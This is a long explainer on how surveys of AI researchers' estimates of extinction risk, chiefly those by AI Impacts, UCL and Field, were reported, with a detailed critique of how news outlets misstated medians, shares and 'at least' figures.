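The "true share" is the share AI Impacts would have found by putting the control variant to all 738 participants. Since 162 people are more than a fifth of that group, a standard correction for small populations reduces the margin to about 7 points. With or without the correction, the sample was large enough to show that a great many participants put the risk at 10% or more, but too small to show whether they were a majority or to determine the median precisely. If the true share were 48%, which is well inside the margin, the median would normally have been below 10%.

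The 2023 survey had 661 answers to the question, which reduced the margin of error to about 4 points, and 51% of those respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Some critics had dismissed the original result because only 81 people answered, but it was evidently not a fluke of a small sample, at least for this wording of the question.

The margin of error doesn't account for non-response bias. Participants were randomly assigned to see the control variant, but they chose whether to take part in the survey. In a forum discussion titled *How bad a future do ML researchers expect*, a reader asked whether worried researchers might have been more likely to reply in 2022. The survey's organisers thought this was possible but that the effect was probably small, partly because the invitation hadn't mentioned risk. Critics of the 10% claim have a stronger objection in the 17% response rate than in the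 4%, because non-response could have skewed the answers.

The claim is correct in a much narrower form than the one that spread. Half of the respondents to one version of the extinction question, all of whom had published at two leading conferences, gave a chance of 10% or more to extinction or permanent disempowerment through loss of control over AI. Weiss-Blatt therefore went too far in calling the claim false. But the popular versions overstated how broad a group the survey represented, and they omitted a companion question whose median answer was half as high.

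### Corrections and later uses

Weiss-Blatt called on both the *New York Times* and *Time* to issue corrections. A copy of the *New York Times* essay printed on 30 April 2023 has no correction, but that was at most a few days after her article, and the newspaper could have added one later. *Time* updated the web page of Tegmark's article as recently as August 2026, and the page still had both sentences about half of AI researchers and no correction. The Center for Humane Technology still had the claim at the top of its takeaways in March 2026.

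AI Impacts does not seem to have objected to the essay. Its results page, last updated in May 2023, lists it among ten notable citations of the survey, five of them from the *New York Times*, with no comment on the essay's accuracy.

Editors sometimes correct mistakes about these surveys. In September 2025, Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* originally stated that 5% of AI researchers believe the technology will lead to extinction. The editors later clarified in a correction that 5% was the median chance that experts gave. This mistake was simpler to correct than the one in the *Times* because Semafor had confused a share of people with a probability. Harari and colleagues had described a real result badly, which an editor could more easily defend as a matter of wording.

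By 2026 the ten percent figure also appeared in the press independently of the survey. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. It also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, who has estimated 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk, who has gone as high as 20%.

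These are the opinions of named individuals, so they don't show what half of a profession believes. Hubinger's estimate is also a much stronger claim than a 10% answer to the control variant, because he was referring to extinction within ten years. The survey question set no deadline and also counted futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

Writers who want a ten percent figure for researchers as a group have had a better source since January 2024, when Grace and colleagues released the results of the much larger 2023 survey.

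## How news outlets reported the five percent figure

The five percent figure first reached the press in 2017, almost six years before Harris and Raskin's talk, and few journalists found it alarming. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey. The team received answers from 352 researchers, 21% of those it contacted.

The abstract of "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" consists mostly of forecast dates. The researchers surveyed gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, and expected AI to beat people at driving trucks by 2027 and at surgery by 2053. The abstract doesn't mention extinction. The 5% median for an extremely bad outcome appears in the body of the paper, in the third of four key findings, after the medians of 25% for a good outcome and 20% for an extremely good one.

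### The 2017 coverage

The paper attracted a lot of attention. Altmetric, a company that tracks how often people discuss research online, ranked it 16th among the most discussed articles of 2017, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's page on *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

Journalists mostly followed the abstract. Weller and Gould (2017) opened their Business Insider article by telling readers not to expect a human at the wheel of an 18-wheeler by 2027. Digital Journal's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything* took its headline from the 45-year forecast and mentioned extinction further down, as "only a 5 per cent" chance. AI Business also led with the 2060 forecast and told readers that the 5% figure "should put our minds at ease".

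Journalists who covered the 2016 survey usually described the 5% figure as low, according to AI Impacts, which counts it among the details they commonly emphasised. Its *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* lists 23 outlets and blogs that covered the survey and briefly describes what each emphasised. Only about a quarter of these descriptions mention danger from AI, but they are short, so other outlets may have mentioned the 5% in passing. The *Daily Mail* and the Finnish technology magazine *Tekniikan Maailma* treated the figure as relatively good news, and *New Scientist* found it less alarming than the likely social upheaval. Axios stressed the risks instead.

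AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also presents the figure cautiously. It ends its list of interesting results by calling it "worthy of special note" when scientists give their own project a 5% chance of ending near human extinction, but acknowledges in the same sentence that the number "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something".

### The release of 4 January 2024

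AI Impacts published the results of the 2023 survey on 4 January 2024 and this time put the 5% median in the headline of its press release. The release called concern about the risk "a prevailing view among experts" and included a comparison with Russian roulette.

The abstract of the preprint by Grace and colleagues would have given journalists a different impression than the release did. It starts with timelines, as the 2017 abstract did. Its account of AI's consequences begins with the respondents' "substantial uncertainty" and the 68.3% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Extinction first appears in a sentence reporting that 48% of those optimists gave it at least a 5% chance, along with the matching figure for pessimists who saw a chance of an extremely good outcome. The abstract then gives the share of researchers who answered 10% or more, but not the 5% median. The abstract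 of the journal version, published in October 2025, also omits the median.

AI Impacts also announced the results that day in a blog post and a series of posts on X, neither of which led with extinction. The blog post presented "six interesting bits in pictures", starting with the finding that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by one to five decades. In the X posts, which DailyAI quoted, extinction came third, worded as "Median 5% or more".

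The phrase "a prevailing view among experts" is defensible if concern means thinking the risk is more than negligible, since 57.8% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Grace and colleagues more cautiously conclude from the wide spread of answers that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that such an outcome is either certain or implausible.

Most headline writers used the exact percentage, but Grace told *New Scientist* that most AI researchers "don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity", and that this was "much more telling than the exact percentage risk". The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) quoted her comment.

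### The headlines compared

*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critical article in Scientific American, described the early January headlines about the survey as "variations on one theme". Small differences in the headlines' wording changed what readers learned.

Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* and Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* were among the bluntest headlines. *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024), from the Minnesota television station FOX 9, kept the words "at least". On the science site IFLScience, Felton (2024) put the number in the line below the headline, *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. The Independent's video of just under a minute, *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists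 say*, included the 5% in its on-screen title.

The last three columns of the table show whether each report mentioned that the extinction question also covered permanent disempowerment, that most respondents were optimists, and that their answers varied widely.

| Outlet | Chance in the headline | Chance in the text | Disempowerment | Optimistic majority | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
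| Semafor | "a 5% chance" | "a 5% chance" | no | no | no |
| Gizmodo | "a 5% chance" | "a 5% chance" | no | yes | partly |
| Felton, IFLScience | "a chance" | "5 percent" | yes | no | yes |
| Washington Examiner | "5% or greater" | "5% or greater" | no | no | no |
| FOX 9 | "at least a 5% chance" | "a 5% chance" | no | no | no |
| The Independent | "a 5% chance" | "a 5 per cent chance" | no | yes | no |

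Felton was the only one of the six to quote the question's wording about disempowerment. He also reported that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave much higher answers. Gizmodo gets "partly" because it called uncertainty the "overwhelming feeling" among researchers and mentioned in a caption that some answered 10% or more, but did not say how many.

Leaving out disempowerment is easier to excuse in reports of the 58% figure, because that figure comes from the outcome question, which doesn't mention disempowerment. The Independent correctly wrote "or other extremely bad outcomes". FOX 9 wrote "and other AI related outcomes", which is too vague because it omits that the outcomes are extremely bad.

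The outcome question also asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Of the outlets in the table that reported a majority's answer, only the Washington Examiner kept a similar condition, describing the risk as one that arises if AI ever becomes more intelligent than humans. But it misreported another forecast, writing that AI had a 50% chance of outperforming people on all 39 of the survey's sample tasks by 2047, when the forecast covered every task humans do.

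Gizmodo's opening sentence makes a subtler mistake by giving a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That wording describes the control variant, whose median was 10%, so Gizmodo understated the median. The 2023 *New York Times* essay had made the reverse mistake, overstating the median.

Semafor gave its readers reasons for doubt from outside the survey. Below the news, it summarised the views of a philosopher who thought AI was not yet advanced enough to cause such a catastrophe, a *Nature* editorial that called for more attention to present harms, and two campaigners who wanted to slow development. It did not mention that two-thirds of the researchers in the survey expected AI to turn out well on balance.

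### From the middle answer to "researchers say"

When Gizmodo wrote that "researchers say" there is a 5% chance, it presented the median of many individual guesses as a joint statement. Newspapers often do the same with economists. If the median forecaster in a poll expects growth of 2%, they report that economists expect 2%, and few people object, because most of the forecasts are probably close to 2%.

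The AI researchers' answers were not close to 5%. At most a fifth of them can have answered exactly 5% on the outcome question, so "researchers say there's a 5% chance" misreports the answers of at least four out of five respondents. A researcher who disagrees with the 5% might say 0% or 50%, whereas economists who disagree with a 2% forecast might say 1% or 3%.

The same thing had happened to the dates in 2017. Weller and Gould wrote that 2027 and 2053 were the years in which AI was "slated to take over" truck driving and surgery. In the researchers' combined forecast, AI had only an even chance of being able to do the work by those years.

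The 5% was a median, but some writers also failed to make that clear. Felton called it "the mean prediction" for both the general and hundred-year variants. The means were actually 16.2% and 14.4%, so this error made the researchers sound about a third as worried as the correct figures would have. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024), which asked whether 5% was good or bad, called it an "average estimate". That wording is vague but not wrong, because a median can pass as an average in everyday English.

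A related mistake is to report the probability as a share of people. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* described the first survey as one of 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". The team had contacted 1,634 researchers, but only 352 responded, and 5% was the median probability they gave. Decrypt later made the same mistake, as did Semafor in the 2025 article it corrected.

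### From "at least 5%" to "5%"

Some outlets also changed the figure's meaning by leaving out "at least". Grace and colleagues reported that 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more. FOX 9 correctly included "at least" in its headline, but wrote in the text below that "almost 58% of respondents said there's a 5% chance". Semafor wrote that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance". BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* converted the percentage into a number of researchers and reported that "over 1,500" put the chance at 5%.

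BroBible's count of "over 1,500" is right for the respondents who gave 5% or more, since 57.8% of the 2,704 people who answered the outcome question is about 1,563. But about 1,020 of those 1,563 gave 10% or more, which leaves roughly 540 who gave 5% or a little above. Around two-thirds of the people these reports described as saying 5% had therefore given a number at least twice as high.

Dropping "at least" therefore suggests a consensus that didn't exist and makes the researchers it describes sound calmer than they were. Lack of space doesn't explain the omission, because "Most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of extinction-level disaster" has twelve words, the same number as Gizmodo's headline.

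Semafor also caused confusion by writing that nearly 58% "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences", which implies that the other 42% thought it couldn't. Many of those people gave small probabilities, such as 1% or 2%, so they did think it could happen. At least 64% of respondents, and probably a good deal more, thought an extremely bad outcome was possible.

The Independent's video reported that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes, but 48% is the share of optimists who gave at least 5%. Applying that figure to all participants made a majority look like a minority. Gizmodo correctly attributed the same statistic to the optimists, but wrote that roughly half of them gave extinction a "non-zero possibility". Because the cut-off was 5%, the share of optimists above zero must have been larger than half.

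### The release, the paper and the newsrooms

The press release probably did a lot to make the 5% figure the main story. The 2017 abstract and most of the coverage were about timelines, whereas the 2024 release and many of the headlines led with extinction. But between the two surveys ChatGPT had also come out, and two widely signed open letters in 2023 had made AI risk a familiar subject for news editors. Some of them might have picked out the extinction figure even if the release had led with timelines. Two surveys are too few to separate the effect of the release from the effect of these other changes.

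Details in the articles suggest what the journalists had read. The Independent's figures of 48% and 68.3% appear in the preprint's abstract, and the article's closing sentence about false information and authoritarian control closely follows the abstract's wording. FOX 9 credited the findings to *New Scientist*, so some of its wording may have come second-hand. Felton and Gizmodo quoted passages from the body of the paper. They had all or much of the results available and still presented 5% as the researchers' overall answer.

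The paper is partly to blame for the confusion. Its abstract leaves out the two simplest figures, the 5% median and the 57.8% of all respondents who gave at least 5%, and gives a percentage of a subgroup instead. A hurried reader looking for how many researchers see a 5% chance will find only the 48%, the figure The Independent used. Felton also repeated the paper's slip of writing "greater than 10%" for "at least 10%".

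The survey team is harder to blame for the missing "at least". The paper gives the figure as a minimum in both its results and its discussion, and AI Impacts' post on X had "5% or more". The release encouraged journalists to lead with the number, but reporters and editors at these outlets, or at the ones they relied on, turned the minimum into an exact figure.

News outlets made the survey sound scarier by leaving out disempowerment and the optimistic majority, but most of their numerical mistakes made it sound less scary. Several reports had alarming headlines but gave figures that were too low. The errors included a mean of 5% when the means were about three times that, a 5% chance of losing control when the median was 10%, and a majority at exactly 5% when most of that majority had answered at least 10%.

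### Later uses

A profile of Grace in *Time* that September had one of the best short versions of the finding. Pillay (2024), in *Katja Grace*, wrote that a majority of respondents saw "an at least 5% chance" of AI causing human extinction "or similarly severe outcomes", which keeps both the lower limit and the wider category. Other parts of the profile were less precise. Pillay wrote that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", but 70% of them, not all, wanted it prioritized more than it was. The profile also said that researchers had brought forward by a decade the date at which machines have a 10% chance of outperforming people at almost every task, but that date had moved by two years, from 2029 to 2027.

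Some later writers cited the surveys without a number. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* reported that AI researchers in surveys see extinction as "a plausible outcome" of AI development. This wording avoids implying that researchers agreed on 5%, and it is close to Grace's own point that most researchers don't dismiss the risk. But readers can't tell whether "plausible" means one chance in a hundred or one in three.

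AI Impacts has also changed how it presents its findings. By August 2026 its home page had the heading *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, followed by "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Neither phrase includes a probability. The number of researchers doesn't match the 2016, 2022 or 2023 survey, so the heading probably refers to a newer one.

In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported the opinions of five well-known people on the odds of doom. Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton put them at 10% to 20%; Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10% to 25%; and Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who now runs AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios explained that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss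 of control over society. It also quoted Hinton's remark that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

The middle estimate of those five is at least 10%, double the median on most of the survey's questions. Axios chose people for their prominence, and the most prominent people in this debate tend to have unusually strong views. Grace had made a similar point to *Time* two years earlier, saying that looking only at "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" gives "quite a different picture" of what researchers think.

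## The reading that most researchers are unworried

Some coverage has also presented the five percent figure as good news. In January 2024 the technology site Decrypt wrote that "only around 5% felt there was a high chance" of AI causing human extinction, citing the same AI Impacts survey that Semafor and Gizmodo covered. A reader would conclude that about 140 of the 2,778 researchers were worried about extinction and the other 2,600 or so were not.

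Decrypt reported the median probability of extinction, 5%, as the share of researchers who saw a "high chance" of it, a group that does not appear in the data. If every researcher had answered exactly 5%, the median would still have been 5%, but either all or none of them would have seen a "high chance", depending on what counts as high.

AI Impacts didn't ask respondents whether the chance of extinction was high, so the closest figure to Decrypt's claim is the share who gave a probability above some threshold. On the outcome question, 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. On the general extinction question, Kauk's range for the middle 90% of answers ended at 70%, so about one respondent in twenty gave 70% or more. Decrypt's sentence happens to be true if a "high chance" of extinction starts at about 70%, a threshold few people would choose.

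Scientific American, in an article hostile to the survey, correctly reported that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more.

Means can be misread in the same way. The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*, another reassuring account of the 2023 results, reported that 52% of respondents expected positive effects from AI, including 23% who expected very positive ones. But 23% is the mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely good outcome, so the 52% is almost certainly the sum of the mean probabilities for the two good outcomes. In fact, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad, so the mistake made them sound less optimistic than they were.

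A sound argument that most researchers are unworried avoids these mistakes by starting from that optimistic majority and adding evidence about what researchers worry about when nobody has mentioned extinction to them. Most of this evidence comes from a University College London (UCL) survey.

### The University College London survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which they think is the largest of its kind. The team, from UCL's Department of Science and Technology Studies, wanted to understand researchers' attitudes and whether the public debate represents them.

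They recruited through arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. They gathered 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories covering AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. They picked 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors at random and sent each an invitation and two reminders, without offering payment.

The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. In that time 7,595 people started it and 5,318 finished. The team analysed 4,260 responses, keeping only completed surveys from people who ticked "yes" on the consent form. Their stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started.

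About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and 71% had a PhD. They came from 92 countries, and a quarter were in the United States. The group was broader than AI Impacts' pool of authors at six leading venues because it included scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI.

On the whole these researchers were positive about AI. Only 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, while 87% thought the benefits were greater or that the two were balanced. (The 87% combines two rather different opinions, because a person who sees risks and benefits as evenly matched may be quite worried.)

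Supporters of the reassuring reading rely most on responses to an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. After trying automatic sorting and finding it unhelpful, the team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, giving each answer up to three. The table lists the four most common worries and several that relate to catastrophe.

| Worry | Share of answers |
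|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, with about 126 people. One respondent, whose answer the team filed under malicious use, wrote that they were not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue but about how people would use far stupider systems.

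Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote an article for a wider audience titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Karanam's answer was "Our survey suggests not". The article concludes more cautiously that most researchers "were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios".

The share depends on which categories are counted. The UCL team separated disempowerment and loss of control from "existential risk", though AI Impacts' extinction question covers them too. Adding "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" to "existential risk" gives 8.4%, and also including "advanced AI" and unspecified "safety" gives 12%. Both totals are upper limits, because one answer could fall into several categories. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and that a larger group worried about control or alignment.

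Even the more generous count, 12%, is a small minority, so it still supports the finding that extinction is not most researchers' main concern. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so researchers were at least twice as likely to name a problem with how people use AI as to name anything resembling a loss of control.

### The case against asking for a probability

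O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question partly because they object to AI Impacts' approach. They argue that the 2023 survey was "framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings". In their view, asking for a probability of extinction wrongly assumes that researchers have special access to the future. They argue that such a question reveals very little about researchers' uncertainty or disagreement and leaves no room for people who think about risk in other terms. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

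They support this with research on how scientists view their own fields. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in 1998 that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed, who see the results but not the work behind them. If that holds for AI, a researcher's honest answer to a question about extinction might be "I don't know". A survey that accepts only a percentage could not record that answer.

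The complaint about hidden disagreement is the weakest of these. Answers ranged from 0% to 70%, which shows the disagreement clearly, but readers can't see it when journalists quote only the median. AI Impacts also asked about risks other than extinction. It says half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example.

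But a question that names extinction can't show whether the respondent would have thought of it unprompted, and the UCL question can. Someone who has never considered the matter may type 5% because it seems like a modest number, then forget about it. The open question leaves such people out of the count. (It has a framing of its own, though. It assumes that something about AI worries the respondent, and it asks for only one thing.)

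A better objection is that researchers may not be able to forecast at all, and Grace largely accepts it. She writes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". She still thinks they are worth collecting because people had often assumed or claimed that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. Sincere guesses from researchers can show that it is false even if the guesses are inaccurate. She adds that governments rely on somebody's guess when they decide whether to rush or regulate a technology, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision.

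This counters the strongest form of the reassuring reading, that experts have looked into the danger and dismissed it. It doesn't establish that the risk is 5%, and Grace doesn't claim it does.

### A top worry and a probability measure different things

The AI Impacts and UCL figures seem to contradict each other. The typical researcher in the AI Impacts survey saw a 5% chance of something like extinction, but only 3% of researchers in the UCL survey named it.

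Suppose that 1,000 researchers answer both surveys. In one case, 34 of them put the chance of extinction at 90% and name it as their top worry, while the other 966 put it at zero. In another, all 1,000 put the chance at 5%, and 34 name extinction as their top worry. In both cases 3.4% name extinction, but the median estimate is 0% in the first and 5% in the second, so readers can infer almost nothing about the median from the 3.4% alone.

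One person can also give both answers without contradiction. A researcher might put extinction at 5% and think it almost certain that AI will fill the internet with convincing lies, as it has already begun to do. That researcher could reasonably name misinformation as their top worry. People choose a top worry partly by how likely a harm is, but also by how soon it will arrive, how easily they can picture it and whether their own work contributes to it.

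UCL's own results show that a low share in the open question can mean little. The team gave respondents a list of possible harms and asked them to select the ones they thought AI could cause. The use of people's data without their consent was among the three most popular choices. Yet when the same researchers had to name one thing, only 4% mentioned privacy and about 1% mentioned training data. Those figures don't show that the other 95% are relaxed about the misuse of personal data, and the 3.4% for extinction doesn't show that the remaining researchers are unworried about it.

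The AI Impacts survey gives similar evidence. Its 2023 respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, but The Decoder reported that they considered disinformation and deepfakes particularly threatening. Grace also writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that researchers often seem to worry more about other problems than about extinction.

The two results still fit together oddly, which counts in favour of the reassuring reading. It is strange to believe that AI has a 10% chance of ending human civilisation and to worry more about jobs. Yet in 2023, 47% of those who answered the general extinction question gave a probability of 10% or more. If the UCL respondents had similar opinions, at least a third of them would put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment that high and still name something else as their greatest worry, even if everyone in the broad 12% group also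 gave such a high number.

Many researchers may not take these probabilities very seriously, giving a number when a survey asks for one but otherwise thinking about AI without it. Or they may believe the number but feel that the catastrophe is remote and beyond their influence, much as people who accept that nuclear war is possible mostly worry about other things. The two samples may also differ, because UCL reached many people outside the leading machine-learning conferences. The UCL team didn't ask for probabilities, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

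The open question does support Karanam's more cautious conclusion that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but the article's title goes further. A person can be concerned about several things at once, so a survey has to ask about a particular threat to find out whether researchers are concerned about it.

O'Donovan and colleagues also go further than their survey supports when they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. Of their respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The team didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, so respondents may have had quite different systems in mind. Even so, it is strange to say that researchers regard AI as ordinary when a majority expect AGI. Among respondents who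 thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't, who were five times as likely to name hype.

### How the two surveys' methods compare

Grace thinks her survey is better than UCL's in most of the ways that matter. AI Impacts published her comparison of the two in its FAQ in October 2025. She noted that UCL's sample was 53% larger, but criticised the UCL survey's response rate, its lack of any reported effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, its choice of whom to invite and its exclusion of about a fifth of completed responses.

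| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | authors at six leading venues | authors of AI papers on arXiv |
| Invitations | 18,459 working addresses | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 | none |
| Took part | 2,778 (15%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | about 14% | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Responses analysed | up to 2,778, depending on the question | 4,260 (4.3%) |

She gives the response rates as 15% for her survey and 4% for UCL's, but these figures aren't quite comparable. Her 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, whereas the 4% includes only the responses UCL kept for analysis. The rates are 15% and 7.6% if we count everyone who took part, and about 14% and 5.3% if we count only those who finished. AI Impacts' response rate was therefore twice UCL's or somewhat more, rather than nearly four times as high.

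Her point about non-response bias holds up better. More than 90% of invited researchers never started the survey. The UCL team sent reminders but didn't pay anyone, and they report no comparison between people who answered and people who didn't. They admit that those who respond to such a survey "are unlikely to be perfectly representative" of AI researchers. The problem is non-response rather than sample size, because with 3,718 answers, chance alone would move the 3.4% by only about 0.6 percentage points in either direction.

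Her other two criticisms are now somewhat weaker. She described the choice of whom to invite as opaque, but the UCL paper, published five months after her FAQ, describes the subject categories, the dates and the random selection. The paper also explains that the missing fifth were left out because the team used only surveys with a "yes" on the consent form. If that accounts for all 1,058 exclusions, the team was ethically required to make them.

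The UCL team replies to Grace in one footnote of their paper. They call her comments "an interesting response" on the methods of both surveys and refer readers to them, without disputing any of her points.

A better response rate in either survey would do little to bring the numbers closer together, because they come from different questions. For existential risk to be the top worry of even 10% of the people UCL invited, nonrespondents would have to name it about three times as often as respondents did.

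### Concern and familiarity

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked researchers how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. According to the abstract, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", though the results section gives 77%. This appears to conflict with the idea that most researchers are unworried.

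The survey was small, with 111 responses from the 1,090 people Field emailed, a rate of about 10%. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, one of the conferences AI Impacts uses, but Field also wrote to around 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and AI safety researchers from the fellowship programme that funded the project. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the respondents. They had little effect on the headline result, because even if all of them agreed with the statement, about three-quarters of the other respondents must have agreed too.

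The meaning of the 78% is less clear, because the statement concerns what researchers should worry about as a profession and mentions neither extinction nor a probability. A structural engineer can believe that engineers should be concerned about collapsing bridges without expecting any particular bridge to fall.

In the same survey, about 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, at least a fifth must have agreed with both this statement and the one about overstated risks. A newspaper could accurately describe these respondents as worried or unworried, depending on which answer it reported.

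Field also tested how well respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent such catastrophes. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract has a slip here, stating that only 21% had heard of the term, when 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better.)

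The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with these ideas. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

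If that is right, the survey is much less reassuring, because the calm of people who haven't looked at an argument is poor evidence that the argument is wrong. But the link in Field's data is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squared, that means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Familiarity was almost unrelated to responses to the statement that produced the 78%, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.09. Field nevertheless writes in the conclusion that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern.

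The direction of causation is also uncertain. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who work in the field know its terms. Safety researchers were far less likely than academics or engineers to call the risks overstated, so their presence alone would produce some correlation.

In a small experiment, Field had respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rate the statements again. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, one might expect a clear explanation from Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, to have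 more effect. But a few minutes of reading is a weak intervention, and only 87 people reached this stage.

AI Impacts' much larger sample shows a pattern similar to Field's and just as weak. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities of catastrophe similar to or somewhat higher than those given by respondents who had barely considered them.

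### Researchers who want to slow down

Most researchers do not favour building AI as quickly as possible, which suggests that they have some worries about it. Tech Brew (2025) reported that about four in ten respondents to the UCL survey disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Field asked when humanity should build AGI, defined in that survey as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. About 42% chose "eventually, but not soon", 7% chose never, and 23% wanted it as fast as possible.

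By late 2026 the preference for caution appeared stronger. Sandle wrote that November that unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, citing the new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a stronger position than rejecting development "as quickly as possible", which UCL tested, because someone happy with the current speed could also reject that. Researchers may have grown more worried after two years of rapid progress, but different surveys reach different people, and a majority among safety specialists would mean much less than a majority among conference authors.

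Employees of the leading companies have voiced concern as well. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not call for slowing it now. Because signing was voluntary, the number of signatories doesn't measure what share of their colleagues agree.

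Researchers can want to slow down without having a high estimate of the chance of extinction, or any estimate. One whose greatest worry is misinformation or mass unemployment also has good reason to want more time, and would belong to both the 97% who didn't name existential risk and the majority who favour a slower pace.

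## Whether five percent is a large or a small risk

IT Brew began its article on the 2023 survey with "Phew", because experts had put the chance of extinction at only 5%, and then asked, "is 5% good or bad?" Grace told the site it was "totally bad news". The AI Daily Brief (2024), a newsletter, noted that some outlets seemed to find the figure terrifying while others suggested it should reassure readers.

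People can understand and accept the same 5% estimate and still disagree about what to do about the risk. One reader may think that slower development would make AI safer, and want governments to enforce a slowdown. Another may think that delay would only postpone the danger, along with any cures AI might find.

### Planes, revolvers and reactors

Writers who think the risk is large usually compare it with a familiar one. In their 2023 essay, Harari and colleagues asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10% chance of a crash that killed everyone on it. The 10% came from a narrower question than the one the essay described, but the mistake hardly affects the comparison. Nobody would fly with an airline whose flights each had even a 5% chance of crashing, since at a hundred flights a day it would lose about five planes daily.

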